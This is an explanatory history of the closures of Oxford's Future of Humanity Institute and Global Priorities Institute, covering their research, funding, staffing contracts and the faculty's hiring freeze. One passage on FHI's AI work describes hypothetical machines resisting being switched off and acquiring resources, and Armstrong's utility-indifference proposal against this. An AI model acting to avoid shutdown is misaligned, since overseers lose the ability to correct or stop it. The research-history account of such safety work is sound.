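# The Closures of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Global Priorities Institute

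## The two institutes and their place inside Oxford University

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) were research institutes at the University of Oxford. From 2005, FHI studied threats to human survival and the long-term effects of new technology, especially artificial intelligence. From 2018, GPI studied the more abstract question of how people with limited resources can do the most good. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024, after a freeze on hiring and fundraising that began in 2020. A four-paragraph statement replaced the institute's website that day, according to the journalist Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. GPI closed at the end of July 2025.

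### What the institutes studied

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and directed it until it closed. According to its closing statement, FHI began as a three-year project and lasted nineteen years. Bostrom brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to work on what the statement calls "big-picture questions for human civilization". The fullest account of their work is the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, by Anders Sandberg (2024), a colleague of Bostrom's at FHI. Sandberg drew on his own memories and those of colleagues, and he warns that the report is neither unbiased nor complete.

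FHI's central subject was existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. A collapse from which civilisation never recovered would count, even if some people survived. FHI researchers studied how likely natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, are to wipe out humanity in any given year. There are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate, so in a 2019 paper Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall looked for an upper bound on the annual probability, based on how long humans and similar species have lasted.

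If the chance of natural extinction were one in 10,000 each year, a species would survive for 200,000 years, roughly the age of *Homo sapiens*, with a probability of (1 − 1/10,000)^200,000, or about two in a billion. Since humans did survive, the true annual risk is very probably lower. But only survivors can look back at the record, so anyone who asks the question will find that their own species survived, however dangerous its past was. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, and Sandberg reports that the estimate drew on years of FHI work on the problem. He also thinks the paper made a strong case that human-made risks now exceed natural ones. That comparison also requires an estimate of the human-made risks, and there is no 200,000-year record for engineered diseases or advanced AI.

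Much of this work rested on longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists argue that a person's welfare matters equally whenever they live, and that future people may vastly outnumber those alive today. Effective altruism is a broader movement whose members try to find the ways of doing the most good, using evidence and argument, and then to act on them. Sandberg traces its theory to Ord and William MacAskill, both Oxford philosophers. Ord argued in 2013 that health programmes in poor countries differ so widely in what they achieve per pound that a careless choice could lose 99 per cent of the possible benefit.

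Global priorities research is the academic study of how people and institutions with limited resources can do the most good. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) conducted this research in philosophy, economics and psychology, and its first director was the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. According to GPI's closing page, the institute also aimed to persuade other academics to take up these questions.

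One of its questions is whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can be better than a smaller benefit that is certain. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain or buy a one-in-a-billion chance of saving ten trillion. The expected value of the gamble, the probability multiplied by the prize, is 10,000 lives, so a donor who maximises expected value takes the gamble and almost certainly saves nobody. Philosophers call a theory with this consequence fanatical, and most people find the consequence absurd. But there is a serious argument for accepting it. It seems reasonable to trade a slightly lower chance of success for a much larger prize. Anyone who makes that trade once has no obvious place to stop, and repeating it enough times leads from the safe option to the one-in-a-billion gamble. Hayden Wilkinson of GPI defended fanaticism in *Ethics* in 2022, and his colleague Jacob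 Barrett defended moderation in a working paper two years later. The dispute matters for longtermism because many proposals for protecting the far future offer a small chance of affecting an enormous number of lives.

### University, division, faculty and college

Oxford is a federation, so "Oxford" can refer to several different bodies. The University itself has a sovereign assembly, Congregation, with just over 5,000 members, most of them academics and senior staff. A smaller body, the Council, is its executive. Council sits above four academic divisions, which make day-to-day decisions on matters such as finance and planning, according to the University of Oxford's public page *Governance and finance*. Each division contains faculties or departments, whose boards and committees report to an elected divisional board, according to the University's *Organisational structure*, written for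 staff. The Humanities Division has nine faculties.

FHI was "a research centre in the Faculty of Philosophy", according to Oxford's statement announcing the closure, which is quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Bostrom therefore reported through the faculty and the Humanities Division to Council. His computer scientists and biosecurity researchers also worked under the philosophy faculty.

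The colleges are outside that chain because they are self-governing institutions with their own statutes and endowments. The University of Oxford's *How we are run* explains that the colleges select undergraduates, house them and give them tutorials, while the University sets the syllabus, runs the examinations and awards the degrees. Many academics hold both a University post and a college fellowship. Such fellowships are scarce for people on research contracts, so an institute's staff could seldom rely on a college for a second affiliation.

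The Oxford Martin School supports interdisciplinary programmes whose members belong to different parts of the University. It began as the James Martin 21st Century School, with money from James Martin, a writer on technology. According to Sandberg, the School paid for FHI's start and encouraged its researchers to say how their findings could change policy. But FHI's administrative home remained the Faculty of Philosophy, so one part of Oxford could fund an institute while another managed it.

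### Who employs the staff and who holds the money

Researchers at an institute of this kind are legally employed by "the Chancellor, Masters and Scholars of the University of Oxford", the University's corporate name. The institute itself is not a company or a charity that can sign its own contracts. The University acts through the unit in which the institute sits, here called the host. According to the University's code of practice, *Employment and career development of research staff*, the relevant appointing authority, usually the head of department, signs the letter that appoints a researcher. An institute's director may raise the money for a post, write the job description and find the candidate, but still need someone else to sign the appointment letter.

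Under the same code, normally only permanent University staff may hold a grant. Senior researchers may hold one jointly with a permanent colleague, or alone if the head of department authorises it and Research Services, the central office for research funding, endorses the decision. Research Services also negotiates grants with funders, and a University job description for that office includes authorising applications and accepting awards on the University's behalf. The University's *Financial Regulations*, in an old edition that mentions a funding council closed in 2018, treat all money the University receives as University income. They require a review of every gift of £20,000 or more. Within approved budgets, they let a head of unit commit up to £100,000 of ordinary spending and a divisional board up to £1 million.

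So when Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, became FHI's largest funder, its money went to the University for FHI's use. FHI had no account outside the University's control from which it could pay a salary. These are general rules, some of them from old editions. They establish who ordinarily holds which power, but only evidence about the Faculty of Philosophy can establish how it used its powers.

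Most Oxford researchers are on fixed-term contracts, which end on a set date unless renewed. *Revealed* (2018), a report in the student newspaper Cherwell, cited an internal document giving the figure as 87 per cent of research staff in July 2017. The University and College Union, which represents academic staff, later put the figure at 88 per cent for research-only employees, according to Research Professional News. FHI's staff were also on fixed-term contracts, like most research-only staff at Oxford.

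The usual reason for fixed-term contracts is money. The University of Oxford's *Our responses to your questions*, written for researchers around 2021 by the office that supports them, explains that almost all fixed-term researchers depend on external funders, who pay for projects over fairly short periods, and that this makes long commitments difficult for the University. British regulations of 2002 protect fixed-term employees from worse treatment than permanent colleagues, and Oxford's code allows a fixed term only where the employer can justify it objectively. The University of Oxford's *Managing and ending fixed-term contracts*, a procedure for personnel staff, lists six acceptable reasons, including that the post belongs to a research project that depends on an external grant and is not expected to outlast it.

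Under the same procedure, the host department and the line manager consider, at least four months before a contract ends, whether the post is still needed and whether they can extend it. If they cannot, the department consults the employee at least three months before the end and confirms the expiry in writing a month before. Staff with two or more years' service get help finding another University job and, if the post is redundant, a redundancy payment. An institute will therefore eventually cease to exist if its host renews no contracts, even if no one is dismissed for poor work.

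Oxford does have an alternative to fixed-term contracts, the open-ended contract that depends on external funding. The University of Oxford's *Policy for transfer from fixed term to open-ended externally funded contracts* (2022) sets out how one medical department considers staff for these contracts after four years' service if there is a reasonable prospect of further funding. The University of Oxford's *Concordat to support the Career Development of Researchers* (2026), the University's plan for the period to 2030, also commits it to relying less on successive fixed-term contracts. The plan covers about 4,000 externally funded researchers, and lists 2,852 research staff in Medical Sciences in 2023/24 and 143 in Humanities. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic. The comparison is rough because the years differ and the 40 included administrators, but an externally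 funded group of that size would be unremarkable in a medical department and was large for a philosophy faculty.

### Long-horizon speculative research

Long-horizon speculative research is work on questions that have no settled method, and whose results may take many years to become testable or to win recognition from a discipline. Sandberg calls such topics "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers do not yet share a framework for recognizing a good answer. In a 1997 paper, for example, written before FHI existed, Bostrom estimated that enough computing power for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. A referee at the time could question his assumptions about the brain or the pace of chip-making but could not check the estimate, and no established field was responsible for checking it.

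Research does not meet the definition just because it is slow or looks useless. A mathematician may spend twenty years on a theorem with no application in sight, but mathematicians agree on what a proof is, and other specialists can check the finished proof line by line. The faculty that employs the mathematician can ask those specialists whether the work is good. Policy work with a near deadline falls outside the definition because its time horizon is short. An adviser who must tell a minister by next month how many hospital beds an epidemic will fill may have to use crude methods, but events will show fairly soon how accurate the estimate was.

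The label fits individual questions better than whole institutes. FHI researchers worked to short deadlines during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they supplied several governments with forecasts. The extinction estimate described above combines standard probability theory with a much less standard treatment of selection effects. GPI's work on fanaticism deals with outlandish cases, but philosophers have long experience judging whether such arguments are valid and which premises to give up.

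This kind of research is awkward for a host because it fits poorly with short contracts. FHI usually hired people for two or three years at a time, and someone then had to decide whether to renew. Good work on a speculative question might be late to produce the usual signs of quality, such as papers in respected journals, or might never produce them, so outsiders can find it hard to distinguish from bad work for a long time.

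### Main dates

The closing pages of the two institutes and Sandberg's report give the following dates.

| Date | Institute | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | FHI | Bostrom founds the institute, initially for three years |
| 2014 | FHI | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2017 | FHI | The Governance of AI Program begins |
| 2018 | GPI | The institute opens |
| 2018 | FHI | Open Philanthropy makes a grant of £13.3 million |
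| 2020 | FHI | The freeze on hiring and fundraising begins |
| 2021 | FHI | The AI governance team leaves the University |
| Late 2023 | FHI | The Faculty of Philosophy decides not to renew the remaining contracts |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI | The institute closes |
| End of July 2025 | GPI | The institute closes |

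## How the Future of Humanity Institute shielded research from academic pressures

Most academics at Oxford teach, and they advance by publishing in respected journals in their discipline. Bostrom wanted FHI's researchers to spend as little time as possible on either. He compared his staff to jewels and told Ough he wanted an organisation that would let them "do their thing with the smallest possible number of distractions".

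### The working model

Bostrom looked for people who could work without a settled method and preferably knew several fields. The senior staff described in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) included Sandberg, who had a doctorate in computational neuroscience, Toby Ord, who had moved from computer science to philosophy, and Eric Drexler, an engineer who had helped to found nanotechnology. Such generalists were scarce, and Sandberg recalls that applicants often cared too much about narrow topics. In 2018 FHI therefore set up the Research Scholars Programme, which gave promising young researchers two years at the institute to broaden their interests.

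FHI's researchers had no teaching duties and very few planning meetings. The pressure to publish in journals also fell over the years, but FHI still assessed their work when their contracts ran out. According to Sandberg, it is practically impossible to dismiss anyone at the University, so short contracts let FHI risk hiring unusual candidates and let go of those who did not fit. He guesses that FHI offered extensions to about 30 per cent of recruits. In his view, this kept people who loved the work and filtered out careerists. It may also have kept people who agreed with the director about which questions were important, and the renewal rate is consistent with either effect.

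By 2016 FHI's website listed three conditions for choosing a research question. It had to be critically important for humanity's future, other researchers had to be neglecting it, and someone at FHI had to have an idea of how to answer it or at least gain a useful insight. The next step was to show that progress was possible. A good example is a 2010 paper in the *Journal of Risk Research* by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg on very unlikely but disastrous risks, such as a particle accelerator destroying the planet.

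Suppose a safety study puts the chance of such a disaster at one in a billion. The study itself might contain a mistake in its theory, its model or its arithmetic, so the full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | study sound) × P(study sound) + P(disaster | study flawed) × P(study flawed).

If a study has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed study leaves a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of disaster from a flawed study is one in ten million. That is a hundred times the figure in the study. These numbers are invented, but they show why a study's reliability can matter more than its result. The paper applied this reasoning to existing accelerator studies and suggested how to make future ones more reliable.

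Once FHI had shown that a topic was worth studying, it tried to bring in other researchers through workshops, conferences and research agendas, and then leave the topic to them. It did this with whole brain emulation, the proposal to copy a brain's functional structure into software. FHI held a workshop in May 2007, Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap the next year, and neuroscientists and microscope engineers elsewhere took up much of the technical work. FHI also dropped topics, such as the ethics of human enhancement, its main subject in the early years. By about 2010 that debate had settled into fixed positions, and AI and existential risk seemed more urgent.

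### How money set the limits

FHI published heavily even in its early period, when it had the least money and only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. For November 2005 to July 2007, it reported 40 journal papers, with 32 more in preparation, plus 43 other articles and book chapters and five books. If those four people wrote all 40 papers, they averaged nearly six each a year. Sandberg writes that members felt strongly constrained to produce academically legible papers, which a discipline could judge by its usual standards. Academics from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, and some candidates had to have work that those panels could understand. Sandberg also accepts that a fair amount of the output may have served to fulfil grants.

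Through one of those grants, the European Union funded ENHANCE, a project on human enhancement, from 2006 to 2008. FHI worked on cognitive enhancement for the project with the neighbouring Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. Researchers produced what the grant required and tried to protect time for the questions that interested them more.

Work on a fundable topic could still be good. In 2006 Bostrom and Ord published the "reversal test" in *Ethics*. Under this test, anyone who objects to raising human intelligence must consider whether lowering it would be better. If both changes seem bad, the objector needs a reason to think that the present level is the best. Without one, the objection probably comes from a bias towards the status quo.

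The insurance project was further from FHI's interests. Amlin, a company that insures other insurers, wanted to know whether the industry's reliance on the same few catastrophe models was dangerous. If one of these models underestimates hurricane losses, every company that uses it will hold too little money at the same time. FHI worked with Amlin from 2013, and by 2015 they had a system for scoring the risk. Ough describes the research as an obligation that came with Amlin's money, and Sandberg calls it useful but not a natural fit. FHI later handed the project over to another Oxford institute.

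Sandberg gives these figures for FHI's main funding:

| Period | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Oxford Martin School | £1.3 million | Founding grant and extensions |
| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School | £1.2 million | Effects of long-range technological change |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | £0.9 million | Systemic risk in insurance |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £0.76 million | Donations from individuals |
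| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, a US charity | $1.8 million | Grants to FHI researchers |
| After 2014 | European Research Council | €2 million | Decisions under radical uncertainty |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | General support |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million | AI, biosecurity and long-term strategy |

The first Martin School grant was less than £190,000 a year, which explains why the early staff was small. It also helps explain the common complaint that FHI's topics were too scattered. Sandberg quotes a reply from those years arguing that, without enough unrestricted private money, FHI had to chase academic grants and do work it considered less relevant, and that it would be unfortunate if donors held that work against it.

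This is a fair defence of the insurance project, but it doesn't explain why FHI's research stayed so broad once the money arrived. In its last years, FHI researchers were writing about alien civilisations, the moral status of digital minds and the physical limits of what a spacefaring society could achieve. Some of these topics are less remote than they sound. If intelligent life arises often but we see no sign of it elsewhere, something may usually stop civilisations from spreading, and that obstacle may still lie ahead of humanity. But arguments like this can link almost any subject to existential risk. Ough reports that the staff who ran the institute sometimes groaned at the researchers' whimsy, which included a whiteboard session on what music would be like with more than one dimension of time.

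Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), an assessment that accompanied its first large grant to FHI, shows what unrestricted money was for. FHI then had an income of about £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants that were hard to predict, and unrestricted reserves of about £327,000. The grant added £1 million to those reserves, and the rest of it was for junior staff. With the larger reserves, FHI could make some job offers without waiting to hear about a pending grant application, and could keep paying a researcher between grants.

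The 2018 award was ten times the first Martin School grant. Sandberg describes FHI's funding from Open Philanthropy as unrestricted, but Open Philanthropy says the largest parts of this award were for the training programme, biosecurity research and AI governance. The exact sum is uncertain. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site, gives $12.25 million, well below the figure Sandberg gives in pounds. The difference may be due to Open Philanthropy's revisions of the sum, which it changed five times up to January 2021.

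FHI peaked at about 40 staff in these years, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors, although much of the 2018 money remained unspent. Researchers could now form their own teams with wide autonomy. The informal habits of a four-person institute no longer worked at this size, and Sandberg thinks FHI "somewhat failed" to replace them gracefully.

### From one chapter to *Superintelligence*

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk, with one chapter on AI. He found the subject deeper than he had expected, especially the possibility of a machine that improves its own design, and the chapter grew into a book of its own. A study group at FHI discussed the work in progress, and its members wrote their own papers. FHI held its first AI conference in January 2011 and circulated an early manuscript there. It also hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and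 Daniel Dewey in 2012. The finished book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, came out in 2014 and became a *New York Times* bestseller.

There is no sign in Sandberg's account that the faculty required Bostrom to publish an article every year, but he would have met such a target easily. Sandberg's notes list at least one paper by Bostrom, alone or with others, for every year from 2009 to 2014, including one on tiny probabilities of vast rewards in 2009, one on harmful information in 2011 and one on the motives of superintelligent machines in 2012.

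A stricter publication target could have changed the book considerably. If Bostrom had needed several articles a year in leading philosophy journals, he would have had a strong reason to divide his material into pieces that referees could judge separately. The 2012 paper shows that some of it could stand alone. A comparison of different routes to superintelligence and the right response to each would have been harder to publish in those journals, because it draws on economics, computer science and political strategy as well as philosophy. It would also have been harder for Bostrom to abandon the book he had planned in favor of one of its chapters.

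FHI put a group of colleagues to work on the same problem, some of them hired for the purpose. This was more distinctive than the five years, since philosophers in ordinary posts also write long books. Bostrom wrote the book without the large grants of later years, while the Martin School was still FHI's main funder. Sandberg also concludes that long-term money with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum.

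Bostrom, as director, was much better placed than most of his staff to risk spending years on one project. A junior researcher who started the same project in 2009 on a two-year contract would have needed a renewal in 2011, when there was only an early manuscript, and another in 2013. A sympathetic director might have granted both if he had the money.

Open Philanthropy raised a related concern in its 2017 assessment. It considered *Superintelligence* FHI's most significant output so far and attributed a substantial fraction of the institute's most influential work to Bostrom himself. Because his own work was already funded and he gave junior staff relatively little guidance, Open Philanthropy thought extra money might produce much less than a proportionate return. It also thought junior researchers might have chosen better projects, or carried them out better, under closer supervision. It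 accepted that Bostrom had deliberately chosen how to spend his attention and that his choice may have been reasonable.

These reservations deserve weight because they come from a source friendly to FHI. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, had co-written papers that FHI published in 2014, and FHI staff reviewed the assessment before it appeared. For the same reasons, the assessment's praise is weaker evidence than praise from an independent review would be.

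### Which AI ideas came from FHI

Sandberg warns that FHI was often not the only early group in a field, and that many of its associates elsewhere did most of the work of building these fields. His footnotes give another reason for caution about crediting FHI. He lists existential risk and "differential technological development", the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, among the concepts that FHI invented. But Bostrom had introduced both by 2002, three years before the institute existed, and FHI later developed and spread them.

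The claim is stronger for two theses at the centre of *Superintelligence*. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine need not have good aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with quite different goals would tend to share certain intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with nearly everything. Together, they imply that dangerous behaviour is likely unless designers take steps to prevent it. Bostrom set out both theses in his 2012 paper, and Armstrong defended the orthogonality thesis at length in 2013. Sandberg credits FHI with formalising discussions already under way in the small AI safety community, not with inventing the ideas.

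In a 2010 technical report, Armstrong proposed "utility indifference" as a remedy for one of these dangers. A machine has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off if its expected value is higher when it keeps running. Suppose that value is 10 units if it continues and 2 if someone shuts it down. Its designers could add 8 units to the shutdown outcome, so that both outcomes are worth 10 and the machine gains nothing by interfering. This proposal was FHI's own work, but Armstrong took the problem further with researchers outside the institute, in a 2015 paper on machines that accept correction and a 2016 paper on agents that people can safely interrupt.

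Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI developers who can move faster by neglecting safety. When the winner takes everything, each team may have an incentive to do so, even though all of them would be safer if none did. FHI also surveyed experts on when advanced AI would arrive, a practice that Sandberg says it pioneered. The surveys mainly showed how little the experts agreed, and Sandberg doubts that the forecasts are accurate.

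Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), also written at FHI, disagrees with much of what his colleagues had written. Many of them pictured advanced AI as a single agent pursuing its own goals. Drexler argued that engineers and companies would have more use for a collection of separate services, each doing a limited task, and that these could provide most of the benefits of superintelligence with less danger. FHI's renewal system had not removed dissent, at least on this question.

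FHI's part in reinforcement learning from human feedback is much less direct. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and developers use these comparisons to train the model to give the answers people prefer. Ough writes that Jan Leike helped to create the method after a period at FHI, and his book also credits Paul Christiano. FHI may have influenced both men, but that influence doesn't make the method FHI's invention. The institute has a stronger claim to a widely used test of whether language models answer truthfully, which Owain Evans developed there with two research scholars.

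The work on AI governance was even more collective. Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda came from FHI's own programme. The well-known 2018 report on malicious uses of AI grew out of an FHI workshop but had authors from many organisations.

### Outside checks on quality

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) could also issue technical reports without approval from journal referees. Its *Archived Papers* lists 26 of them, including Armstrong's on utility indifference and Drexler's on AI services. FHI used the series for papers that it considered too brief, too technical or too far from mainstream interests for a journal. Issuing a report could also make work available sooner. The paper on AI races came out as a report in 2013 but did not appear in a journal until 2016. The drawback was that nobody outside FHI had to approve a report before the institute released it under its name.

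Bostrom kept a score on a whiteboard of how well FHI was doing, and was believed to update it at night. The score usually rose and occasionally fell. When Ough asked how he calculated it, Bostrom replied that the details were "shrouded in mystery". He was evidently joking, but FHI had no obvious alternative measure.

Much of FHI's work still went through peer review. Its members published in *Ethics*, *Risk Analysis* and *Science*, among other journals. Some AI researchers doubted that AI safety involved any real science, and Sandberg writes that FHI members began to publish at AI conferences partly in response. Peer review was a useful test of particular results, such as a proof about interruptible agents, but it was least able to help with the questions that mattered most to FHI, such as whether superintelligence is likely this century.

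Another weakness, which Open Philanthropy noted in 2017, was that FHI's technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology was "somewhat limited". This might reduce its credibility or lead it to miss important points. Open Philanthropy expected recent and forthcoming hires to help, and the institute did more technical work afterwards. But hiring generalists makes this problem likely, because a group that covers many subjects will usually know less about each than specialists do.

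It is unclear how Oxford's philosophers judged the work. An academic from another department told Ough he had the impression that they "didn't have much regard for it". This is an anonymous, second-hand report of a general attitude, with no mention of any particular paper or mistake, so it is some evidence that the work had low standing but very little evidence that it was poor.

Sandberg replies to FHI's detractors that many of its topics once drew sneers and later became part of respectable debate. He also thinks that the rapid progress of AI in the 2010s and 2020s partly vindicated the institute. FHI deserves credit for choosing to study AI early, when few mainstream thinkers expected it to advance quickly. But an idea can become respectable without being true, and fast progress in AI doesn't by itself establish what goals a superintelligent machine would have. In its closing statement,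 FHI claimed to have made a major contribution by showing that rigorous research on humanity's future was possible. The papers on flawed safety studies and interruptible agents support that claim for questions narrow enough to state precisely, but they are weaker support for the institute's broader judgements about the future.

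## What the host faculty controlled, and how it wound the institute down

Bostrom could choose FHI's research questions, but he needed the University, and usually the Faculty of Philosophy, to appoint researchers, renew contracts and release grant money. Until about 2020 this arrangement mostly caused delays. Then, by FHI's account, the faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising money, and in late 2023 it decided to let the remaining contracts run out.

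Nearly all the evidence comes from FHI's side. Sandberg worked at FHI for eighteen years, and Ough relied heavily on interviews with him, Bostrom and their colleagues. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment to Ough. The University answered Ough's detailed questions with the same few sentences it had issued when FHI closed.

### Appointments and pay

At its peak, FHI had 40 people on two- or three-year contracts, so it had to fill or renew between 13 and 20 posts a year just to stay the same size, and it needed the faculty's administrators for each one. Bostrom told Ough that the faculty was used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and looking for a replacement 40 years later. He was exaggerating, but the difference in workload was real. A former member of Bostrom's team recalled that FHI once lost a new recruit because the faculty moved so slowly.

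The faculty's rules also limited whom FHI could hire. Sandberg writes that senior appointments were "nearly impossible to arrange" for people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. This was a serious restriction for an institute that studied pandemics and AI, although philosophers are poorly placed to judge whether a biologist deserves a senior post. Sandberg adds that FHI could not hire people without a conventional academic background, such as a research post at an elite university, and that this sometimes excluded candidates from under-represented groups. He gives no names or numbers, so it is hard to tell how often this happened. Such requirements can also be a safeguard, because they make it harder for a director to hire on judgement that nobody else can check.

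FHI had to follow Oxford's pay scales even when its money came from outside donors. Carrick Flynn, a Yale law graduate, started at FHI as an unpaid volunteer doing office chores and later became a junior administrator. Bostrom told Ough that this job paid next to nothing because of the University's salary rules. FHI therefore could not offer a good administrator a competitive salary, and it depended on people who believed in its mission enough to accept low pay.

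### The 308 emails

Flynn was also the administrator behind FHI's best-known complaint about Oxford. A funder had awarded the institute a small grant and the University had accepted it, but FHI couldn't spend the money until it was in the institute's account within the faculty. Getting it there took 308 emails, and FHI's staff began to joke about a unit of administrative work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails.

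At five minutes an email, one Oxford is about 26 hours. That is negligible for a grant of several million pounds, but for a small one the administrator's time could use up a good part of its value. The delay may have mattered more, since FHI could not use the money to pay anyone until the process was over.

Flynn confirmed the number in a comment on Sandberg's report on the Effective Altruism Forum, but he was probably the source of the story, so his comment is not independent support. Without the emails themselves, it is impossible to tell how many of them the faculty's procedures required and how many resulted from mistakes or disagreements on either side. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an earlier FHI administrator who had dealt with the faculty for four years, replied to Flynn that the administrative load "was not just about the faculty". The episode is good evidence that the last step in receiving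 a grant could be very slow, but it does little to establish who was to blame.

### The forecasting grant that Oxford could not accept

During the first wave of COVID-19, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project that advised several governments. According to Sandberg, it reached 10,000 users a day. Kulveit wanted to expand it to produce medium-range forecasts for the whole world and warn about a possible second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. But the University found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

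Kulveit told Ough that there was "some mismatch" between the timescale of the crisis and the timescales on which academics process grants. He worried that the same would be true of other risks FHI studied. Three months may be a normal time for a university to approve a contract with outside engineers. That delay makes little difference to a book on ethics, but a forecast of an epidemic's next wave is useless if it arrives after the wave.

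Ough writes that FHI staff believed delays like this led to deaths. That is possible, but only if the larger project would have made accurate forecasts and governments would have believed them and acted differently as a result. Nobody can check this, because the larger project did not exist.

The funder probably made the offer in the spring or summer of 2020, since a warning about the second wave would have been useful only before or during that autumn. Ough dates the freeze on hiring and fundraising to late 2020. If he is right, Oxford's ordinary procedures stopped the project before any special restrictions on FHI began.

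### The money FHI did not spend

According to Sandberg, the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy awarded in 2018 was the largest donation in the faculty's history at that time. He reports that FHI never spent a large part of it because the faculty had too few administrators to process the appointments and then stopped FHI from making them.

Research institutes spend most of their money on salaries, so control over appointments is in effect control over spending. The faculty could limit the institute's spending by leaving posts unfilled, without taking the grant away or refusing any particular payment.

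Nobody has given an official figure for the unspent part. An anonymous commenter under Sandberg's report put the sum in hand in 2020 at £10 million or more, but this was a guess, based only on Sandberg's remark that a large part remained. In the same discussion, the philosopher Richard Chappell called a freeze on fundraising "extremely unusual". Universities normally encourage their researchers to bring in money. The anonymous commenter replied that a group with so much money could survive without raising more. That is true, but it makes the hiring freeze the more important of the two, because FHI could not use its reserves to hire researchers.

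### Everyday rules for staff

The University's rules on computers, travel and purchases also applied to FHI's staff. Ough reports that staff got into trouble for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without a risk assessment. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. After FHI moved to Trajan House in 2021, the University did not let its employees use the nap room there, although people from the charities in the same building could.

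Each of these disputes was trivial, and in some of them the faculty had a fair complaint. An employer liable for accidents abroad, for example, has an obvious reason to ask for risk assessments. But the disputes gave the faculty and the institute many occasions to annoy each other.

A more serious loss came in 2022, when FHI became unable to update its own website, as Sandberg mentions in an appendix. The mission statement that staff had written in 2020 was the last version posted there. Sandberg doesn't explain how FHI lost access, so it may not have been the faculty's decision. The loss made FHI look inactive to outsiders while its staff were still publishing research.

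### How a freeze can end an institute that has money

The effect of a freeze depends on how long people's contracts last. Suppose an institute has 40 people on three-year contracts, a third of which expire each year. The table shows how many people are left if the host bans new appointments, first with no renewals and then with 30 per cent of expiring contracts renewed. The figures are illustrative and do not come from FHI's records.

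| Years since the freeze began | No hiring, no renewals | No hiring, 30 per cent renewed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 27 | 31 |
| 2 | 13 | 21 |
| 3 | 0 | 12 |

With no renewals, the institute has no staff left after three years, however much money it has. If each person costs £75,000 a year, employing 40 people in the first year, about 27 in the second and about 13 in the third adds up to 80 years of work and costs £6 million. An institute that started with £10 million would still have £4 million when the last person left.

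The final column uses Sandberg's guess at the proportion of recruits whose contracts FHI extended in normal times. At that rate, a ban on new appointments would by itself remove 70 per cent of the staff in three years. FHI had chosen to let most people go after one contract. This let Bostrom take chances on unconventional candidates, but it also made FHI unusually dependent on recruitment, so a hiring freeze was much more dangerous. Once he could no longer replace people, he could have tried to keep more of them, but he would have needed the faculty's agreement for that too.

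FHI declined more slowly than the middle column shows. It still had staff in April 2024, well over three years after the freeze began. Any of them on a contract of three years or less must have started it after April 2021, when the freeze was already in force. Unless all the remaining staff had longer contracts, the faculty must have kept approving some renewals or appointments. This agrees with Ough's account, in which the freeze was occasionally relaxed after negotiation, and with Sandberg's report, which refers to "hiring freezes" in the plural.

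Even a partial freeze does damage that the table doesn't show. Researchers who see colleagues leave without being replaced have a strong reason to look for another job before their contracts end, and the best will usually find one soonest. Sandberg writes that the freeze led FHI to lose lead researchers and especially junior ones, and he thinks these departures severely reduced the institute.

### From the new chair to the freeze, 2018–2020

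Several former members of FHI told Ough that relations with the faculty got worse after Timpson became chair in 2018. In the same year FHI received its largest grant and began two new programmes for young researchers, so the faculty had to handle more appointments than ever before. Either the new chair or the extra work could have caused friction, and the staff's recollection of the timing doesn't show which did. Timpson's own view is unknown.

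Bostrom dates FHI's decline to before the hiring freeze. He told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on the institute in 2019 or 2020, when the faculty was adding rules and procedures that he thought were meant to slow it down. Some of his staff were worried too. In 2019 they listed things that could destroy the institute in a shared document and voted on them. One participant told Ough that many people suggested some form of administrative trouble, and that a hiring freeze was one of the specific possibilities. Someone else warned that too much of FHI's research was ending up in private documents that nobody outside would read, and the participant noted that the list became another of these. That warning got ten votes, and the most popular suggestion got fifteen.

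According to Ough, the freeze on new staff and new research scholars nevertheless came as a shock. He also mentions other measures but does not describe them. Every former staff member he spoke to believed these measures were meant to throttle FHI's work, but the faculty's reasons remain in dispute.

The sources differ on when the freeze began and who was responsible for it. The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement and Sandberg both say only that it began in 2020, and both attribute it to the faculty. Ough dates it to late 2020 and writes that the University froze FHI's ability to hire. The dates are compatible, and the difference over who was responsible may be only one of wording, since the faculty is part of the University. But someone above the faculty could also have made or approved the decision, and FHI's staff might not have known this because they dealt with the faculty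 day to day.

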